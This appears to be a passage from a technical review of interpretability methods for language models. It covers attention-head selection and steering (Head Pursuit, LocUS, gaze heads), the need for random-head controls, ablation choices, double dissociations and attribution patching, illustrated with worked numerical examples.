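Michel and colleagues then set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in performance. Most heads mattered little, and those with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. The debate therefore moved from how attention maps look to what happens when a head is changed. But if two heads do the same job, removing either one may have no effect, so a head that seems unimportant when removed alone may still matter.

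Attention maps still provide some information, since a head that gives a token zero weight moves nothing directly from that token. The token may have influenced the output anyway, if an earlier head copied its information to another position.

### Three ways to choose heads

Researchers can choose attention heads by where the heads attend. For example, to find heads that help a model describe part of an image, they can ask the model about that part and rank the heads by how much attention each one gives it.

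Another way to find heads is to train a linear probe on each head's output. Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues used in 2023 to make a LLaMA model more truthful, ranks heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out texts and steers with the best ones. A 2026 successor by Izawa and colleagues steers a model's persona. It first picks the most influential layer, then the heads in that layer whose outputs align best with a steering vector, rather than those with the most accurate probes.

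The remaining option is to study which words a head's output makes more likely. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) describes each head with a few rows of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into logits. Each row is the direction that raises one token's logit.

These methods can choose different heads because a head can carry information about a property without expressing it. Suppose one head uses information about whether a text is an apology to move a name, while another adds a vector that makes "sorry" more likely. A probe might work equally well on both, but only the second head's output would be close to apology words. In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) found that probes could read a property from many heads, but only a few heads had outputs strongly aligned with words for it.

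### Head Pursuit

Basile and colleagues run a set of texts through the model and average each head's output over the tokens of each text. This gives a matrix $H$ with one row per text. They then look for a small number of token directions that can reconstruct all the rows, using an algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Start with the residual $R=H$, the part of the output not yet explained.
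2. Take the inner product of every token direction with every row of $R$. Choose the token for which the absolute values have the largest sum.
3. Find the combination of all tokens chosen so far that fits $H$ best by least squares.
4. Subtract this fit from $H$ to get a new $R$, and repeat.

For example, suppose a head's outputs on two texts are $(4,1,0)$ and $(3,-1,1)$, the direction for "France" is $(1,0,0)$ and the direction for "Spain" is $(0,1,0)$. The sums are 7 for "France" and 2 for "Spain", so the algorithm picks "France" first. The residuals are then $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,-1,1)$. The algorithm picks "Spain" next, which leaves only a 1 in the last coordinate. The squared values in $H$ add up to 28, so the two words explain $1-1/28$, or 96%, of the head's output.

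The first step on a single text is the same as the logit lens, an older method that multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Head Pursuit looks for tokens that explain many texts together, and after each choice it looks only at what remains. This makes the list less repetitive. In Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, Basile and colleagues found heads such as these when they used trivia questions as the texts:

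| Their label | First five tokens from Head Pursuit | Five tokens from the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Nationality | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Months | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
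| Numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

They selected these heads as examples, so the table doesn't show how many heads have such clear topics.

To find heads for a chosen concept, Basile and colleagues keep only the token directions for a list of related words, usually run the method for 50 steps, and rank the heads by the share of their output that these directions explain. They then multiply the outputs of the top heads by a factor $\alpha$. A factor above 1 strengthens the heads. To suppress them, they use $\alpha=-1$, which reverses the output instead of removing it. Reversing a head's output changes the residual stream twice as much as setting it to zero, so these results don't show what removing the head would do.

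They tested this on toxic text, with one set of web prompts (RealToxicityPrompts) and one set of prompts designed to provoke toxic answers (TET). The web prompts came with an instruction not to say anything nice. The table gives the number of toxic outputs, with the unchanged model at 1:

| Prompts | Heads reversed | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
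| | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Reversing 32 heads reduced toxic outputs by 34% on one set and 51% on the other. The random figures are medians over ten sets of heads, each with as many heads per layer as the chosen set and none in common with it. This control makes it unlikely that reversing an arbitrary 32 heads in those layers would have worked. Toxic words that Basile and colleagues left out of the search also became 28% and 44% less frequent. But the logit lens did nearly as well on the web prompts, and neither toxicity measure would detect whether the text got worse in other ways.

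Their image-captioning experiments provide more evidence about spillover. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which takes both images and text, reversing 16 heads cut colour words to 18% of their normal frequency, while a standard caption-quality score stayed at 91%. Multiplying 16 sentiment heads by 5 made sentiment words about five times as common and left the quality score at 90%.

The quality score doesn't always reflect important errors. After the researchers reversed the heads for quantity, the caption "Two men holding a large check" became "Man holding a check", which is still fluent but gives the wrong number of men. A user who wanted fewer number words might not have wanted a false description.

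Reversing random heads sometimes reduced performance too. When Basile and colleagues reversed 32 random heads in the image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy on traffic signs fell to a median of 38% of normal. Reversing the chosen heads reduced it to zero. Without the random heads for comparison, a drop to 40% would have looked like a strong result.

### Restricting what a head adds

Tallini and colleagues' method, LocUS, uses one search to choose which heads to steer and what to add to them. When the contrasted texts are imperfectly matched, the difference between their mean activations also includes unintended properties, and adding it to fewer heads doesn't remove them.

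LocUS first lists about 140 words whose frequency differs most between texts with and without the property. It scores every head by the share of the head's output that those words explain, and keeps heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average. This leaves 32 to 49 of roughly 1,000 heads in the smaller models. For each remaining head, LocUS translates the word directions into the head's 128 coordinates and finds the 20 directions that best reconstruct its output. It then projects the difference of means onto the space these directions span, and adds only the projection.

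Tallini and colleagues tried to reduce toxicity, turn positive film reviews negative, and reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Lower values are better in every column of this table. Toxicity and review sentiment are given as percentages of outputs, and sycophancy as a score from 0 to 100. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, here the openings of Wikipedia articles.

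| Model | Property | No steering | Difference of means, all layers | Li and colleagues | Izawa and colleagues | LocUS | Perplexity before and after LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Toxic | 23.7 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.2 → 8.2 |
| | Positive | 63.0 | 25.4 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 0.9 | 6.8 → 11.6 |
| | Sycophantic | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 7.2 → 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Toxic | 24.1 | 4.2 | 33.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 10.7 → 13.5 |
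| | Positive | 65.8 | 36.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 0.7 | 8.3 → 13.8 |
| | Sycophantic | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 14.9 | 10.7 → 20.4 |
| Llama-8B | Toxic | 13.2 | 2.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 9.4 → 14.3 |
| | Positive | 67.5 | 31.8 | 18.5 | 51.8 | 11.9 | 8.5 → 13.6 |
| | Sycophantic | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 9.4 → 11.4 |

LocUS had the largest effect in seven of the nine cases. It also beat the difference of means on all three properties in a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. LocUS still reduced toxicity by 75% to 99% with a word list and steering vector built from a separate collection of human-written comments.

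How much steering reduces capability depends on the measure. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the unsteered model in all nine cases, partly because Tallini and colleagues rejected any steering strength that reduced MMLU accuracy by more than 1% on validation questions. They allowed perplexity to double. In one case, positive reviews in Mistral-7B, LocUS raised perplexity from 6.8 to 11.6, while the ordinary difference of means raised it only to 6.9. LocUS steered further but also reduced fluency more, so the table doesn't show which method would steer further at equal fluency.

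The word list also limits what the method can find. In DeepSeek-7B, the first five words for the highest-scoring sentiment head were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", which describe the topic rather than the sentiment. Those words explained only 11% of the head's output. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that LocUS works only for properties that appear as differences in vocabulary. Sycophancy often means agreeing with a false claim in ordinary words, which might be one reason LocUS failed on Llama-8B, although the other methods failed there too.

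The LocUS paper reports no test with randomly chosen heads. LocUS scales its changes to match the total size of those made when steering every layer, but applies them to only a few heads. This concentration alone might explain part of the gain. The probe-selected heads are only a partial control for this, because there were as many of them as LocUS heads, but they were steered with a different range of strengths.

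### Gaze heads

A researcher can steer a head by editing its output, which changes what it adds to the residual stream, or by changing where it attends. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) takes the second approach in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that receives an image as a sequence of tokens alongside the text.

They showed the model comic strips with six panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. If $A_{k,k}$ is the total attention that a head sends from the last token of the prompt to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, then

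$$\text{gaze score}=\frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k}.$$

They call the 100 highest-scoring of the model's 1,152 heads gaze heads. Most are in layers 20 to 28 of 36. When the model described a whole strip without being asked about a particular panel, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the description.

To steer the model, Gandikota and Bau added a large number $\delta$ to the gaze heads' scores for one panel and subtracted it from their scores for the others. They then asked a question about the strip as a whole. Another language model judged which panel the answer described:

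| Heads redirected | Answers that described the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads with unusually high attention to the image | 69.0% |
| 100 heads with the most concentrated attention | 60.2% |
| 100 random heads from layers 20–35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Guessing would give 16.7%. Steering worked best with about 100 heads. Ten gaze heads gave 45.3% and 200 gave 73.0%. Steering also worked on photographs, where the model named an object in the chosen region 76.5% of the time, versus 25.9% with control heads. Similar heads existed in several other models but not in the LLaVA models or Bunny-3B.

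The choice of control affects how specific the result looks. When Gandikota and Bau drew the random heads from all those with below-median gaze scores, the control's score rose from 14.6% to 38.6%, which is more than twice the 16.7% expected from guessing but still far below 83.1%. They also counted an answer as a miss if it was nearly identical to the unsteered answer, even if it described the target panel. This rule mainly lowers the score of heads that have no effect, and helps explain why the control scored close to zero in some models, well below the guessing rate.

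### Where the extra attention comes from

A head's attention weights sum to one, so a panel can gain attention only if other tokens lose it. Gandikota and Bau leave the scores of text tokens unchanged, but the softmax still reduces their weights. Suppose a head gives 5% of its attention to the target panel, 15% to the other panels, 30% to the text of the prompt and 50% to an attention sink:

| $\delta$ | Target panel | Other panels | Prompt | Sink |
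|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 6% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 0.4% | 17% | 28% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

With $\delta=1$, the head mostly shifts attention between panels. With $\delta=3$, about 71% of the target's gain comes from the prompt and the sink. With $\delta=10$, the head practically stops attending to the question.

Gandikota and Bau found that $\delta=10$ worked almost as well (79.8%) as their default of 10,000. They describe it as a much softer intervention, but adding 10 to a score multiplies the panel's weight relative to the text by about 22,000, so both settings probably take nearly all of a typical head's attention away from the text. The only weaker setting they tried, $\delta=1$, gave 33.2%.

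### Random heads can steer too

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined such methods with many more random controls. They varied the phrasing of the question, the images, and the tokens at which they measured attention. Two random halves of the same data gave sets of 100 heads that had 96 to 99 in common. Changing the images left a median of 84 in common, changing the type of question left 55, and measuring attention at different tokens left 49. Two groups using different types of question or measuring at different tokens could therefore disagree on about half of the same model's visual heads.

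To measure steering, they arranged four photographs in a grid and asked a question with four lettered answers, each matching one photograph. They redirected the heads first to the photograph with the correct answer $c$ and then to one with a wrong answer $d$, and compared the probability of the correct letter:

$$\text{steering score}=P(c\mid\text{heads on }c)-P(c\mid\text{heads on }d).$$

Damage that doesn't depend on the direction of steering lowers both terms and cancels out. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.6.

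Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing each with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. At the default strength of the Gaze Heads code, no chosen set steered significantly better than its random sets. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and heads chosen with the gaze-head question on comic strips scored −0.003. With only one random set for comparison, chosen heads could therefore appear much better or much worse than random, depending on which set was drawn.

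A small pilot at a lower strength of 3 gave different results. Two of the sets scored 0.87 and 0.79, while their random sets averaged −0.10 and 0.20. Gaze heads chosen on comic strips also beat all of their random sets (0.31 against an average of −0.13), but those chosen on photographs did not. The pilot used only five random sets for each chosen set, too few to establish that the chosen heads were special.

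Strength might matter so much because very strong steering also removes nearly all attention to text, according to the softmax calculation. In another experiment, Kadir and Sonntag stopped 200 random heads from attending to text, and the probability of the correct answer fell by 0.72 on questions that the model could answer from text alone. Losing attention to text could therefore make the results of very strong steering erratic for any set of heads, although nobody tested this explanation directly.

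Blocking the heads' attention to the image gave clearer results. It reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 0.11 for two sets chosen by measuring attention at the tokens of a question such as "Find the truck". All 250 random sets had smaller effects, and their average effect was close to zero. Blocking heads chosen with the original gaze-head method had no detectable effect. The model therefore seems to depend on some of the sets, even though strong steering didn't distinguish them from random ones.

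None of this refutes the 83.1% on comic strips. Kadir and Sonntag measured the probabilities of letters on grids of photographs, while Gandikota and Bau judged written descriptions, where random heads may vary less. But comparing the gaze heads with a single random set gives only weak evidence that they are special. Running the original test with 100 random sets at several strengths would mostly settle whether they are.

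### Controls for a claim about steering heads

The four studies of steered heads used very different controls:

| Study | Random sets | Matched by | Check on spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basile and colleagues | 10 | Number of heads in each layer | Caption quality for images |
| Tallini and colleagues | None | – | MMLU and perplexity |
| Gandikota and Bau | 1 | Number of heads and a broad range of layers | Incoherent answers count as failures |
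| Kadir and Sonntag | 20 for steering | Number of heads in each layer; also attention to the image | Comparison of two steering targets |

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen heads, the chance of such a good rank for a set that is no better than random is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

The lowest possible $p$ is 0.5 with one random set, 0.09 with ten, and 0.048 with twenty. A researcher who tests several sets of heads needs many more random sets, so Kadir and Sonntag used 250 for their two most promising sets in the blocking experiment.

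To test a claim that strengthening 30 heads makes a model apologise, researchers should compare those heads with at least 100 random sets from the same layers, scaled so that the total change to the residual stream is equally large. They should test several strengths, including weak ones, because strengthening any heads might have an effect at the default strength. They should also include prompts where an apology would be wrong, and check whether the text remains accurate as well as fluent. Finally, they should word the same question in several ways, since Gandikota and Bau's results ranged from 64.7% to 83.1% across different wordings.

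Researchers who choose heads by vocabulary also need to compare steering them with a simpler method, which is to directly raise the logits of "sorry", "apologise" and the other words on the list without changing any heads. If this produced equally good apologies, choosing the heads would have added no control over the output.

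## Testing candidate units by removing them

A unit can respond to apologies without helping the model to understand or write them. Researchers remove, or ablate, the unit to test whether the model needs it, much as neuropsychologists study what patients can no longer do after a stroke.

### Single and double dissociations

Suppose that removing a set of units, A, lowers a model's accuracy by 20 percentage points on grammar questions and by 2 points on arithmetic. A may serve grammar, or grammar may just be more fragile. If both tasks rely on the same general-purpose units, and grammar fails once 10% of them are missing while arithmetic survives until half are missing, then removing a moderate number of those units will hurt grammar much more than arithmetic.

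A second set, B, whose removal harms arithmetic and spares grammar would rule out this explanation. Psychologists call the two results together a double dissociation. If $\Delta(X,t)$ is the drop in accuracy on task $t$ after removing set $X$, it requires

$$\Delta(A,\text{grammar})>\Delta(B,\text{grammar})\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta(B,\text{arithmetic})>\Delta(A,\text{arithmetic}).$$

Each inequality compares two removals on the same task, so a difference in difficulty between the tasks can't produce the pattern.

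AlKhamissi and colleagues cite a single dissociation in people. Patients with damage confined to the brain's language areas have serious trouble with language but largely keep their arithmetic, general reasoning and theory of mind. A double dissociation would also require patients with the opposite problem.

Even a double dissociation doesn't show what the units compute. If every grammar question has a verb as its answer and every arithmetic question has a number, set A might only help the model output verbs, and set B might only help it output numbers. Removing each set separately would then produce a double dissociation, although neither set does any grammar or arithmetic. Researchers can test for this with tasks that need different skills but have the same kind of answer.

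### What to put in place of the activation

A researcher can replace an activation with zero, with its mean, or with its value on another input. Suppose an MLP neuron has an activation of 5 on "The keys on the table", 1 on "The key on the table", and 3 on average. Each unit of activation raises the logit of "are" by 0.5 relative to "is". For the plural sentence, the three choices have these effects:

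| Replacement | New activation | Change in the logit of "are" relative to "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.5 |
| Mean | 3 | −1.0 |
| Value on the singular sentence | 1 | −2.0 |

Zeroing also removes the activation of 1 that the neuron has in both sentences, which carries no information about grammatical number. If the neuron is never inactive in ordinary text, zeroing it also gives the later layers an input that they never received in training. Replacing the activation with its mean removes only what distinguishes this sentence from others. Replacing it with the value from the singular sentence uses an activation that the model does produce, but one that is evidence for the wrong answer. This changes the activation twice as much as using the mean does, because the mean here is halfway between the values for the two sentences.

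Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared all three in Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They chose the 0.1% of MLP neurons most important for one task, replaced their activations, and tested the model on other tasks. The table gives the drop in accuracy on tasks from the same domain, in percentage points, with the drop on tasks from other domains in brackets:

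| Domain | Value on another input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

All three methods harm performance in the neurons' own domain more than in other domains, but the size of the harm differs severalfold. Most of the 32.9-point drop in formal reasoning comes from pushing the model towards a wrong answer, since removing the neurons' information causes a drop of only 6 to 8 points.

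The effect of zeroing also depends on the kind of unit. Zeroing an MLP neuron removes only what that neuron adds to the residual stream. Zeroing one coordinate of layer 20's output removes everything that the embedding and the first 20 layers added to that coordinate.

### Why random units are the minimum control

Removing any thousand units may do some damage. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed a random 1% of the units in Gemma-2B, a small open model, it completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumped over the lazy lamb" instead of "dog". So, as with attention heads, removing the chosen units has to lower performance more than removing the same number of random ones.

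Removing candidate neurons can have a much larger effect than removing random ones. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that removing key neurons from Llama-3 changed part-of-speech tags by 46.3% for verbs, 22.3% for nouns, 59.2% for adjectives and 37% for adverbs. Removing random neurons never changed them by more than 5%. But this comparison can't show whether the verb neurons matter specifically for verbs or for every part of speech.

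Even with equal numbers of units, the chosen units may be in different layers from the random ones or have larger activations. Layer outputs pose another problem because each layer adds to the same stream. A coordinate that responds to sentences after layer 10 will often still respond to them after layers 11 and 12. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1% of the layer outputs is 1,310 units, which could be about 41 coordinates chosen in all 32 layers. Zeroing those in every layer would destroy them completely, whereas a random 1% is scattered over many coordinates that later layers can write to again. A fairer control would zero random coordinates in the same layers as the chosen ones.

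A stricter comparison uses units that the same procedure selected for another task. Those units should affect that task about as much as the chosen units affect theirs. A double dissociation also requires this comparison.

### When later layers compensate

A unit can be important even if removing it has little effect. Han and colleagues mention people who had one brain hemisphere surgically removed early in life and still developed close to normal cognition. That recovery takes years, but a transformer can compensate within a single run, without any learning, because each later block takes the changed residual stream as its input.

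Suppose unit A detects a plural noun and raises the logit of "are" by 2. A later attention head also detects the noun, but it adds only 0.5 when A's signal is present and 2 when that signal is missing.

| Removed | From A | From the later head | Total | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | – |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The later head | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

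Both components look unimportant when tested separately, although together they account for the whole effect. A researcher can discover this by removing both, because the joint drop of 2.5 is much larger than the sum of the separate drops. A researcher can also remove A while holding the later head's output at its value from the intact run. The drop is then 2, which is A's direct contribution.

Some compensation happens without a backup component, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each block uses it. Suppose rescaling gives every vector a length of 1, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Zeroing the first coordinate of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1 instead of 0.8, and if it supports the same answer as the first, the increase makes up for part of the loss.

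A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a unit does nothing. Such compensation may partly explain why Antverg and Belinkov could usually zero hundreds of coordinates in multilingual BERT without changing its output. Removing hundreds of units at once reduces the problem, since the backups are more likely to be among them, but it can't show which of those units mattered.

### The language network

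AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the localizer for the human language network on 18 language models. They recorded every output coordinate of every layer at the last token and, for each one, computed a t statistic comparing the size of its activations on sentences and on strings of non-words. The units with the highest t values formed the model's "language network".

They then removed the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of units from ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of these sets has about 164 units. Removing even this set lowered scores on three collections of language tests by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random sets of the same size. After losing the top 1%, none of the five models shown could complete "The quick brown fox", and Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool".

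The units also behaved like the human language network in other ways. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled non-words. They also responded less to equations and C++ code than to sentences. A small set of them predicted recordings from people's language areas better than a random set did. This is evidence that the localizer found units with a consistent role in processing text.

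Removing the language units gives much weaker evidence that their role is specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input, and therefore fails every task that it receives in words. A researcher can give a patient with aphasia a sum in digits or a puzzle in pictures, but a text model receives every test as text. The experiment therefore found no spared ability to contrast with the loss of language, as a dissociation requires. The damage was uneven, though. Performance fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and classifying its sentiment than on two tests of inference between sentences.

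The method gave mixed results for reasoning and social tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues used hard and easy arithmetic to find units corresponding to the brain's multiple-demand network, removed the top 1%, and tested ten instruction-tuned models on 4,914 multiple-choice maths questions. If these units support demanding thought, removing them should hurt performance most on the hardest questions, and this pattern was clear in three models. Units found with the theory-of-mind localizer appeared specialised in four models when tested on 620 short stories about moved objects. The study used only three random sets of units per model for comparison, so a few of these results could be due to chance.

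### The contrast localizer fails a larger test

Jamaa and colleagues tested the same two localizers more thoroughly in August 2025. They zeroed 1% of the layer outputs in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared the top units with 15 random sets per model and with the "bottom" units (the lowest activation). They used three benchmarks for theory of mind and three for mathematics, two of which included images.

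Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, the text-only maths benchmark, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing either the top units or the random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the arithmetic units did more damage than removing the theory-of-mind units, which is the opposite of what a double dissociation requires.

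The result for the bottom units is less strange if the ranking used the signed difference between the two conditions. The lowest-ranked units would then be those that respond more strongly to easy sums than to hard ones. Like neuron S in the invented example of apology detectors, they would be highly selective in the other direction, so there would be little reason to expect removing them to be harmless.

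The rest of the result is harder to dismiss, though the method may have affected it. The localizer always selects 1% of the units, and with so few stories, about 1% of unrelated units would reach a t of 2.5 by chance. Jamaa and colleagues may therefore have removed many units unrelated to beliefs. Their scoring could also hide an effect. They scored generated answers, and a damaged model can lose points because it no longer answers in the right format. And a model that gets 60% on two-option questions can lose only ten percentage points before it reaches chance.

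Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to find clear theory-of-mind units to the stimuli. They report that a much larger set of stimuli yielded units with a causal role. They used these units to investigate whether theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) share mechanisms in language models. If the two share mechanisms, removing theory-of-mind units should harm both abilities (an association) rather than theory of mind alone (a dissociation).

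Their behavioural results also link the two abilities. Across 48 models, accuracy on 22 theory-of-mind datasets correlated with accuracy on 16 pragmatics datasets at r = 0.68, and predicted it better than general language ability did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence for shared mechanisms "suggestive", which seems right, because better models tend to be better at everything, and removing units that help a model follow any story would also harm both abilities. An association is convincing only if removing the same units does not harm an equally difficult third task.

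### Selecting neurons by their estimated effect

A localizer selects units by their responses and tests only afterwards whether they affect the output. Attribution patching estimates the effect directly. It starts from two inputs with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". If $\mathcal L$ is the logit of the first input's answer ("are") minus the logit of the second's ("is"), neuron $i$ gets the score

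$$s_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is its activation. The first factor is the amount by which the activation would change if a researcher replaced it with its value on the other input. The second is the rate at which $\mathcal L$ changes with the activation. Their product is a linear estimate of how much the replacement would reduce the model's preference for "are". Three invented neurons show how this differs from selection by response:

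| Neuron | Plural sentence | Singular sentence | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to number and affects the verb | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Responds to number only | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Affects the verb but hardly responds | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.3 |

A t statistic would rank the first two neurons equally if their activations varied by the same amount.

The method is also fast, because running the model on both inputs and calculating the gradients once gives a score for every neuron. Replacing the activations one by one would take about 2.5 million runs for each pair of inputs in the largest model that Han and colleagues studied.

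But the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the later head from the compensation example takes over only when A's signal becomes very weak. The effect of removing A, as estimated from the gradient, would then be 2, although the actual effect is 0.5. The gradient can also underestimate a neuron's importance. If either of two neurons is enough for the right answer, a small change to one of them may have no effect, so both get a score near zero. Researchers therefore still have to replace the activations of the selected neurons and measure the effect.

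### Forty-six tasks in six models

In August 2026, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to look for the main divisions of human cognition in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Most tasks had about 1,000 pairs of inputs, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", and they kept only the pairs in which the model got both inputs right. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores at the last token, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

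They measured the overlap between two tasks' lists with the same ratio as Suau and colleagues. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If two lists are equally long, they therefore share about 23% of their neurons when the tasks are in the same domain and 6% when they aren't. Two random lists would share about 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce. The domains still overlap less than one would expect from a general-purpose reasoner.

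To test the neurons' effects, Han and colleagues took the list for one task and ran the model on another, replacing those neurons' activations with their values on the second task's alternative input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points if both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points if they did not:

| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
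|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Comparing the first and last columns shows the double dissociation, because both refer to the same tasks. The difference was significant for every domain except social reasoning (p = 0.146). Social reasoning is the domain closest to the theory-of-mind tests that Jamaa and colleagues ran, so the two studies disagree less about it than their main findings suggest.

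The average of 25.9 overstates the typical effect. Of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within domains, 380 are in formal reasoning, which has the largest drops. If all four domains counted equally, the average would be 19.1. Many formal tasks are also closely related. For example, subtraction problems written in symbols ("132 − 129 =") and in words are separate tasks, so part of the effect is transfer between two versions of subtraction.

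Replacing activations with their values on the alternative input is also less likely to harm other domains. Suppose the neurons for addition are active during a grammar question, and equally active for "key" and "keys". The replacement leaves them unchanged, so accuracy can't fall even if the model needs them to read the sentence. The method tests whether neurons carry the difference between two versions of a question, but can't detect whether they carry something both versions need. Zero and mean ablation don't have this limitation, and in Qwen2.5-32B they still harmed a domain's own tasks more than others, so the limitation doesn't fully explain why the harm is selective.

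This may also be why removing "language" units was catastrophic in one study and almost harmless to reasoning in the other. Sentences differ from non-words in everything that makes text readable. The minimal pairs for grammar differ in only one feature, such as whether a noun is plural, so the neurons they pick out are needed for much less. In one example, Han and colleagues zeroed the top 5% of neurons for each domain and asked Qwen2.5-32B about an old rubber band. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote correct sentences but got the physics wrong. This example illustrates the double dissociation, but it is only one question.

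### Could the tasks' wording explain the four domains?

Tasks in the same domain have similar prompts. Stories about people mention feelings, for example, and sums contain numbers. Han and colleagues therefore checked whether prompt similarity alone would sort the tasks into the same four groups. They scored each grouping on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of text similarity, which used sentence embeddings, scored 0.39, and the model's own token embeddings scored 0.04.

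They also tested whether two tasks from one domain share more neurons than the similarity of their texts would predict. The tasks did share more, but only by 0.14 standard deviations when text similarity was measured with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for three simpler measures. Much of the overlap in neurons may therefore reflect shared subject matter.

Another control used GPT-2 small, which answered 77% of the language pairs correctly but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 4.4 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, its ratio fell to 1.6. So the data and method alone don't produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 differs from a 70-billion-parameter model in many ways besides its ability to solve these tasks.

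Neither control accounts for the format of the answers. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two solved examples and a one-word label, and most of the formal tasks have a number as their answer. Neurons that prepare a number for output at the last token could be important for both arithmetic and code tasks without contributing to the reasoning in either. Testing arithmetic questions with answers such as "larger" or "smaller", and social questions with numerical answers, would help separate reasoning from format.

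### Grammar units

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selects layer outputs by their responses, as the localizer studies do, and uses minimal pairs, as Han and colleagues do. The pairs come from BLiMP, with one set for each grammatical phenomenon. The paper covers seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

The selection was consistent. When the researchers split a phenomenon's pairs in half and chose the top 1% of units from each half, the two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units. When they instead labeled grammatical sentences at random, the lists shared 1%, the overlap expected by chance. The researchers then zeroed the units chosen from one half and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed random units.

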